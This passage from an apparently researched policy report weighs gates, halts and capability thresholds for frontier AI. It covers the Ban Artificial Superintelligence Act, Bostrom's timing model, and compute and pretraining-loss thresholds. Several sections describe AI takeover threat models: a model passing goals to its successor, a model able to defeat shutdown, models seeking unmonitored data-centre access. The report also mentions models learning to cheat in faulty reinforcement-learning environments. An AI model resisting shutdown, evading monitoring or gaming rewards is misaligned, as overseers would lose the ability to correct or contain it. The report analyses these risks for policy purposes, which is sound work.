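| Alder-2 | 1 March 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
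| Alder-3 | 1 September 2026 | 1 June 2027 |
| Alder-4 | 1 March 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| Alder-5 | 1 September 2027 | 1 June 2028 |

Alder could start selling Alder-4 in March 2027 but could not use it to help build Alder-5, which would be finished three months before Alder-4 was allowed to do research in December. If Alder-4 had a hidden tendency to pass its goals on to its successor, it would have no chance to interfere with Alder-5's training. Alder's customers and outside researchers would also have up to nine months to notice a problem before Alder-4 could do research.

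The rule also has a larger effect when progress is faster. At the pace in the table, Alder's researchers work with a model one or two generations old. If AI speeds up the work so much that Alder finishes a model every month, they have to use one nine generations old. The group therefore argues that people who doubt AI will improve itself rapidly should find the rule fairly painless.

The rule, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, requires no evidence of alignment, so Alder-4 may start work on 1 December however badly it has behaved. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research and whether to exempt safety work and monitoring.

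The group's ideal measure, if regulators could run it well, does require evidence. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that a company's work over the coming period leads to a permanent loss of human control. The government would combine their estimates and cap the risk, perhaps at 1% a month for each company. Developers could then advance when they had a strong safety case, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient.

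Even a 1% risk accumulates when it is taken repeatedly. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches about 40% after 17 months. The AI Futures Project gives a similar figure in its own example, where regulation lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% under full-speed development to 40%. It concedes that this is enormous next to the one-in-a-billion standard for aircraft. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk intolerable. The AI Futures Project accepts the 40% risk in its example because American rules alone can't provide much more than a year before China catches up, whereas an international agreement might provide decades.

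The group is confident that strict limits should begin around the time AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help now, though all want to start with moderate ones.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in Congress on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system.

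Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the permanent ban covers AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

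The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and having any one of them would make a system illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and mentions the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, even for use inside a company.

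Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The objection is sound, because the sponsors themselves announced the bill by warning that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Deception would cover even more models than automated research, since almost any fluent chatbot can write something misleading. According to the sponsors' summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies might be able to repair some models. But it is hard to see how anyone could remove the ability to deceive from a general model without making it much less useful. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the definition may reach further than its sponsors intend.

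The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Meeting those conditions would show only that the government was ready to regulate, not that anyone had solved alignment. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department, submit plans before development, and get its approval before public release.

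The ban on superintelligence itself has no end date and no condition for lifting it, which makes it stricter than the MIRI agreement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill for this reason in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He could accept a pause, even one lasting several years while researchers learned more about alignment and regulation, but not a permanent ban by one country. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. That bill would apply until people had better control of the situation, which would make it closer to a conditional halt.

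### Whether passed tests can justify the next step

Gates and halts can both require evidence of safety, but they differ on whether evidence from today's models can justify building more capable ones. Suppose Alder passes a test after every model from Alder-4 to Alder-10, then trains Alder-11, the first model that could defeat every attempt to shut it down. All the earlier results came from models that lacked that ability. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has handled petty cash honestly for years might still steal if given control of the whole company's accounts, and the petty cash records would not help anyone predict it. On this view, each passed test brings Alder closer to a failure it can't repair, because it allows Alder to build a more capable model.

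A clean record would be weak evidence of safety even if every model posed the same risk. If each model had a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance that 20 in a row caused none. Nobody would accept a risk anywhere near 14% for an aircraft, and an aircraft's safety record includes far more than 20 flights. Those who want a halt conclude that developers need to understand why a model is safe before they build it, because they could never collect enough successes to show it afterwards.

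Supporters of gradual gates can answer that a good gate would not depend on counting successes. A safety case also has to cover the next model, including what happens if it is more capable than expected. The AI Futures Project would have assessors ask whether the company has a plan for catching a model that seeks unmonitored access to its data centres, and whether somebody has the authority to switch the model off. The evidence would then include how well people could contain the system if it were misaligned. Small steps help because Alder-11 will resemble Alder-10 more than it resembles Alder-4, and because the company can stop using a model that misbehaves.

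The best part of their reply is that a halt does not avoid the problem, because a future project would eventually have to build the first superintelligence, and its evidence would also come from weaker systems. The years-long record of success that Scher and colleagues want from alignment researchers would come from models that could not take over. If development resumed after a long halt, with far more chips available, the next step might be larger than any under a gradual approach. Time spent with more capable models could also be more useful, since those models can help with alignment research. The AI Futures Project would therefore rather slow down most at the later stages than use all the available delay now.

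Scher and colleagues reply to the last point that a model can help with alignment only if it is already aligned, or if people can get honest work out of it when it isn't, and they doubt that anyone could be confident of either. Researchers would also have plenty to study during a halt. Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023, that models were still too weak to study, has less force after the Hugging Face break-in.

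The reply shows that waiting cannot make the first superintelligence free of risk, and that "stop until safety is shown" has to mean until the evidence is much better. But it does not show that small steps are safe, because they help only while people can still recover from a failure. A developer using gates therefore has to recognise the last step from which recovery is possible before taking it. Scher and colleagues say no reliable method exists for predicting when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project would wait for full automation of software engineering before insisting on strict limits, but it warns that by the time people agree AI has reached that milestone, AI may already have passed more dangerous ones.

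## The case against making progress wait for rules

Requiring AI developers to meet standards before they proceed, or halting their work, holds back AI that could be useful, and some opponents think supporters of these measures barely consider this loss. Others accept that AI is dangerous but expect the rules to require the wrong things, protect the biggest companies or give somebody too much power.

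### The Trump administration's objections

President Trump mostly denies the danger. In September, two days after the chief executives called for a slowdown, he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", though he allowed that guardrails were possible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the fears "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also wants speed because the United States is competing with China. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping.

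Calling the fears a hoax does not explain the Hugging Face break-in. Trump has also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control, so his administration seems to take some of the danger seriously.

His advisers have a better argument. David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House until March, dared the companies to slow down on their own but opposed giving them anything in return. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would override product liability. He thinks the prospect of enormous damages already gives companies a reason to be careful. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that a company that considers its technology unsafe can simply stop, according to Business Insider.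 Neither man objects to a company setting its own conditions for building more capable AI. Bloomberg reported that Sacks would accept standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent.

Liability deters ordinary harm well but catastrophe poorly. If Alder, the invented developer, is worth $100 billion, it loses the same $100 billion whether its model does $100 billion of damage or $5 trillion. Courts also act after the damage, which is too late if nobody can undo it. From 9 December, the European Union will hold makers of standalone software strictly liable for defects, while the AI Act's duties still apply. Whether a company can realistically stop alone, as Sacks and Kratsios suggest, depends on its rivals.

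### What a year of delay would cost

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case against long delays. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, instead of about 40. On life expectancy alone, building it would beat never building it unless the chance of killing everyone was above about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

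A gate would delay superintelligence, not rule it out, so the choice is between launching now and launching later. Suppose 8.2 billion people are alive, a successful launch ends all deaths, a failed one kills everybody, and a gate delays the launch by one year. About 62 million people die in that year. If the chance of failure today is 10%, whether the delay saves lives overall depends on how much the year's work reduces that chance.

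| Chance of failure after a year | Expected lives saved by waiting | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 8 million | 62 million | Launch now |
| 9% | 82 million | 62 million | Wait |
| 5% | 410 million | 62 million | Wait |

Counting all 62 million deaths against waiting slightly overstates the harm, since some of those people would have died in a failed launch anyway. Waiting breaks even if it reduces the chance of a failed launch by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

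Whether the wait is justified depends mainly on how much safer the year makes the launch. The starting risk hardly matters, because cutting it from 50% to 49% saves as many lives as cutting it from 10% to 9%. If Alder spends the year filling in forms, 62 million people die with no gain in safety, but if it learns to detect deception in its models, the wait could save several times that many lives.

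The starting risk matters more for long delays. To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk starts at 5%. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. By this calculation, such a long slowdown makes sense only to someone who thinks the risk is high today.

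Bostrom's own model gives the best waiting time as

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives no wait at all. If the risk halves every year, it gives about 19 months. For most of the cases he considers, Bostrom finds that the best delay is at most a few years.

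But Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years of remaining life. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76% of the population a year. Using that rate instead increases the wait in the first case from zero to nearly five years. Five years is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the case for launching at once still depends heavily on the assumption that deaths are spread evenly.

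The argument also depends on whose interests count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and ignores what living people want. Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a small risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. In a comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach. If future people count too, extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8.2 billion lives, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a year's wait.

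Other dangers are a reason not to delay AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered pathogens, so delaying it tends to reduce the total risk only if AI is a large part of that total. Delay also means less wealth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year. Counting longer lives as well, it finds that the benefits outweigh the dangers if the dangers from that year of science reduce later people's welfare by less than about 0.2% a year on average.

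Some opponents fear that a short delay would become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress relies on investors' momentum and that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long collapse in funding. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand, since people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. Grace is probably right that a delay would not last forever, but a funding collapse could still stretch one year into ten, and a gate's supporters should weigh that risk.

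Even a good gate will sometimes hold back a safe AI model, so the harm from delay counts against every gate. Yet Bostrom's work also supports gates that depend on test results. When he adds safety tests to his analysis, the best policy is to launch soon if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. He notes that no fixed delay can do this. He would place the wait late, once the system exists and researchers can study it directly, but he doubts that regulators could write precise enough criteria.

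### Standards written too early

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, sees the same difficulty in laws that states are already writing. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), he describes proposals in Utah and Washington that would require AI companion services to remind users, as often as every hour, that they are using an AI tool. Nobody knows whether this would help, and constant reminders might teach people to ignore the important ones. He complains that many state laws don't require anyone to collect evidence on whether they work, and have no sunset clause to make them expire unless legislators renew them.

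A frontier standard could go wrong in the same way. If the law required Alder's monitoring software to catch 95 of 100 planted flaws, Alder would work on that, even if researchers later found that its models were more likely to cause harm in some other way. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which compliance work crowds out work that reduces risk. He also thinks that a pause that comes too early would make people less willing to accept one when it mattered.

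Expiry dates are a partial answer, but a law can also lapse because legislators are busy or fighting about something else. In 2025 a widely supported American law on sharing information about cyberattacks expired during a government shutdown, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. It would be safer to let the specific test expire each year while keeping the duty to pass one. The regulator would then have to defend or replace the 95-in-100 test, and Alder could not wait for the duty itself to lapse.

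Frazier would reserve intervention for proven risks at the frontier. That works for harms that start small, but it would be a bad rule for an irreversible loss of control, because the risk might not be proven until the disaster happened.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic reason to doubt that AI must wait for rules. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being like a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society will change only as fast as people and organisations can, however quickly models improve. They want a broad set of defences, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected of these.

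A resilient hospital can keep treating patients when its computers fail, and a resilient software company can repair a flaw before many attackers use it. These defences work even if the developer of the model used in an attack ignored every rule, whereas a gate on development works only if developers comply. But people can prepare only for abilities they know about, and they may not know what a model still in internal use can do. Holding that model back while others patch their systems would help resilience.

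Narayanan also attaches a condition to the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), where he defends the "normal technology" view "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement. Participants in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) disagree about how likely that is. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who thinks it is too early to pause, puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software within three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's figure is low enough to make an immediate halt look hard to justify, but even a 10% chance of such rapid improvement is a good reason to have standards ready that more capable AI would have to meet.

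The argument about premature standards is therefore strongest against detailed rules that are hard to change. Some opponents go further and say that nobody yet knows what to test, which would be a reason not to make progress conditional on any standard today, though supporters of a halt see the same ignorance as a reason to stop building more capable AI.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

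Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, saying it would use rules to hold back newer competitors. Ben Thompson, who writes about technology strategy, allowed in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the wish to pace the frontier might be sincere, but argued that it would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Trump said that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", which contradicts Sacks's claim if both men meant the same rules.

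Evidence from another industry gives Sacks's worry some support. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

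Safety testing could have a similar effect because much of its cost is fixed. If tests and audits cost $25 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $25 billion and 5% at one earning $500 million. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting smaller developers, as California does for its heaviest duties. Frazier reports that start-ups say such exemptions do not spare them the burden.

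Exempting companies by revenue also leaves a safety gap, since a company with no customers can train a dangerous model. It would be better to exempt weaker models, whoever builds them, and to charge for the tests in proportion to revenue. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar when it waives the application fee for a small company's first drug. A deadline for the regulator's decision would also help, because a five-week wait that is a nuisance for Alder could ruin a start-up with two months of cash. Most of the argument about large companies no longer applies with these changes, so it is an objection to badly designed rules.

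### The power to refuse

Making AI development wait for alignment standards gives somebody the power to block it, and Bostrom lists several ways this could go wrong. Governments might build strong controls to enforce a pause, then use them for other purposes. If they exempted national security, AI work would move into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that somebody would use AI to seize power. A temporary restriction might also become permanent because the officials in charge always had a reason to wait a little longer.

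Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, make a related argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would leave the most powerful systems to a few companies and governments. He thought wide access would let many more people find faults and build defences. He also thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

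This objection to gates at release is serious because an open model may be unable to pass one. If Alder published the weights of Alder-4, anyone could run the model without Alder's monitoring software, so Alder could never meet a condition that relied on that software. A high threshold would exempt most open models, but above it the gate would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Howard's view is hardest to accept for those models, since a defender may need months to repair a weakness that an attacker can use in a day.

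The American government already has some power to block AI models. Trump signed an order in June 2026 that let companies decide whether to submit new models for official review. But Garekar reported that in the same month the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law to impose the ban.

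A well-written gate could limit this discretion. The law could require the regulator to publish the test and approve any developer that passes, set a deadline, allow an appeal to a court, and apply the same conditions to the government's own projects. Some discretion would remain, because judging alignment takes more than reading a score, so the objection partly applies to every gate. But without a gate, the executives of a few companies decide for everyone else. Dividing the decision among a regulator, outside assessors and a court would make it harder for any one of them to abuse, though developers would wait longer for an answer.

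## What a threshold should measure

Opponents who say that nobody knows what to test mostly mean alignment, but a rule must also define the point at which a model is capable enough for its requirements to apply. For Alder, the invented developer, that point was a pretraining loss of 1.60. Lawmakers have mostly preferred training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold could also use a capability index, a single score for a model's ability estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Other options are tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

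A good measure would give warning before a dangerous model exists, mean the same thing at every company, be hard to manipulate, and rise when the danger rises. None of the five measures does well on all four criteria.

| Measure | Foresight | Comparability between companies | Resistance to gaming | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good, because developers plan it in advance | Good, if everyone counts the same operations | Fair | Weak, and weaker each year |
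| Pretraining loss | Fair, because developers can forecast it and watch it during training | Good only on shared texts, with an adjustment | Weak without auditors | Moderate, because it misses later training |
| Capability index | Weak, because it needs a model that can do the tests | Good with the same tests and budget | Weak if the developer runs the tests | Moderate |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Weak to fair | Fair | Fair with skilled outside testers | Strong for the dangers they cover |
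| Speed-up of AI research | Fair, because it warns about later models | Weak | Weak | Strong for recursive self-improvement |

### Training compute in law

A developer has to reserve chips before a training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use. A common rule of thumb is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable values the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces it trains on. With 500 billion values and 30 trillion pieces, pretraining takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator could use this estimate to apply a requirement to the run before there is a model to test.

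Supporters of a halt warn that a fixed compute threshold will allow more capable models over time, because developers keep getting more ability from the same compute. They put the improvement at threefold a year, which is close to the estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects. These include Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, and Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement a year. At the threefold rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

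On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan all set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so a figure that lawmakers chose to identify the most capable models already misses some of them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high, so a regulator without access to company records could easily misjudge whether a model crosses the threshold.

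SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic as a company if even one of its models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But some duties apply to each new frontier model, including publishing a transparency report at release. Those duties would not cover a Claude model trained with less compute than the threshold, even if it was the best model in the world.

Whether a model is below the line also depends on which operations count. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The European Union counts all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic training data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a separate test for distillation, which means training on a frontier model's outputs. It would have covered a model made this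 way if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Suppose Alder spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10²⁵ on generating synthetic data. California's wording mentions the first two, which add up to 9 × 10²⁵, just under its threshold of 10²⁶. The European method counts all three, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁶. Both totals exceed Europe's threshold of 10²⁵, so the difference wouldn't matter there. But an American law that combined the European method with California's threshold would cover Alder's model, and SB 53 might not.

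Lowering the figure would catch more frontier models, but also a growing number of ordinary ones. The European law handles this better than the American ones by treating compute as a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or effects match those of models above it, and the provider of a model above the line can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. Officials then use compute to choose which models to look at first, and it works reasonably well for that purpose.

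A limit could instead apply to all the compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. This would include the experiments that lead to better training methods, which a count for one finished model leaves out. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not use its remaining chips for safety research or for serving customers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a narrower definition that tends to include doubtful work and leaves out activities that use little compute. Officials would have to decide what each large job was for, which is much harder than counting operations.

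### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss measures what the compute achieved, so it takes better training methods into account. The technical name is cross-entropy loss, and OpenAI's charts call it log-perplexity. Developers cut a text into N pieces, called tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. The model reads the text in order and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is

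L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L.

Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 0.10, then gives "like" 0.20 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 2.30, 1.61 and 3.00. The loss is their average, 2.30, and the perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 10.

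Small differences in loss matter because they add up over a text. A model whose loss per token is 0.06 lower than its predecessor's assigns a 100-token passage about 400 times the probability, since e^(0.06 × 100) is about 403.

The loss can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Only the loss above this unavoidable minimum reflects the model's shortcomings. If the minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss. Nobody knows the true minimum, so we can't tell how much room for improvement is left.

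Comparing companies' models is awkward because the companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose models from two rival companies, Alder and Birch, predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. Alder's tokenizer, the software that cuts the text, produces 250 tokens, and Birch's produces 300.

| | Total loss | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
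| Alder | 300 | 250 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Birch | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 2.7 |

Under a limit of 1.10 per token, Birch would have to stop and Alder could continue, although neither model is better. A developer could also change its own score by changing its tokenizer. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, from a set of study notes, notes that changing the vocabulary size alone can reduce perplexity.

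The fix is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. If the passage has 1,200 characters, both models score 0.25 per character. The companies would also have to use the same texts, because code is usually more predictable than conversation, and keep those texts out of their training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build such a dataset fairly easily. That seems right, and comparability is the most fixable weakness of pretraining loss.

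### OpenAI's figures and the warning they give

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of texts from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki forecasts that the next new capabilities will appear at about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

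Most of the fall in loss comes from the recent models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, leaving out an internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The speedup depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's estimates range from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

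A limit is useful only if people have time to prepare before developers reach it. The mathematics model is 0.06 from the start of Pachocki's range.

| Yearly fall in loss | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

Part of that time has passed, because the count starts with a model OpenAI has already built. At the old rate, Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act and officials could take the full 18 months to prepare for the first required assessment, with a year left before developers reached 0.70. At the new rate, developers would reach 0.70 long before the assessment.

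It is also possible to know when the loss will reach 0.70 without knowing what a model can do at that point. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's range is a reasonable guess, extrapolated from recent progress by somebody with unusually good information, but it isn't based on a theory of why 0.70 should be dangerous and 0.72 not.

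### Doubts about the data

The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If that tokenizer split the code into 3% fewer tokens, an uncorrected loss of 0.91 would rise to 0.94 without any change in the model. The switch would then make the early part of the curve look flatter than it should, but it could not by itself explain a break two years later, in 2026.

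The test texts are code, which could also distort the results. Developers now train models on more code than they used to, so newer models might improve faster on this test than they do in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and found that the three scores rose and fell closely together. That makes the distortion less likely, although OpenAI's models could differ.

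The fall may also be real but temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research, and the break in METR's chart falls at about that time. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and 0.70 is more than five months away.

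Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling steadily before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company that had not fallen behind on pretraining would have less catching up to do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the two companies used different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

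Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break to match the one in loss. In a research note that METR describes as unpolished, three of its researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use the long reasoning they can write before they answer. That skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves, and OpenAI's models have differed in their mix of this skill and low loss. The explanation is plausible but so far only a hypothesis.

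The safest assumption when setting a threshold is that the warning time is uncertain and could be short. If the new trend continued, a regulator who had planned for 2.7 years based on the old one would find that decision hard to justify.

### What a limit on loss would miss

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to basing a limit on loss because it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, which can be a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index.

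| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

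OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models trained with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from training done after pretraining.

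Kaplan isn't a neutral judge. Anthropic's tokenizer would put the company closer than OpenAI to an unadjusted limit, and the scores in the table come from Anthropic's own index. But Ivanov reached a similar conclusion without relying on either company's figures. He estimated how scores on Epoch AI's index depend on tokenizer-adjusted loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

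About 52% of the progress would continue under a cap on loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%), so an advance of 20 points would take almost three years instead of one and a half. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for closed frontier models, or if companies could improve their models only through later training. They would then put more money and talent into that training, so the cap might slow them by less than half.

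Kaplan fears that shift for another reason. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In a badly designed environment, a model can learn to earn rewards by cheating. If a cap on loss led companies to train more in such environments, it could make models less capable but more likely to misbehave, which is the most serious objection to using loss alone. Capping reinforcement learning compute as well would reduce the danger.

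The other weakness of measuring loss is that developers could manipulate it. Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training, with almost no effort, so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

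An auditor would spot that trick by reading the training code, or by training the model briefly to see whether a better predictor was hidden inside. Other cases are less clear, because a developer might have a good engineering reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps in a text, and either method could worsen ordinary next-token loss. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, provided nobody sabotages it deliberately, but a developer facing a limit has a motive to do so. The best protection may be that the developer's researchers need an accurate loss figure for their own experiments, and an auditor could ask to see that figure.

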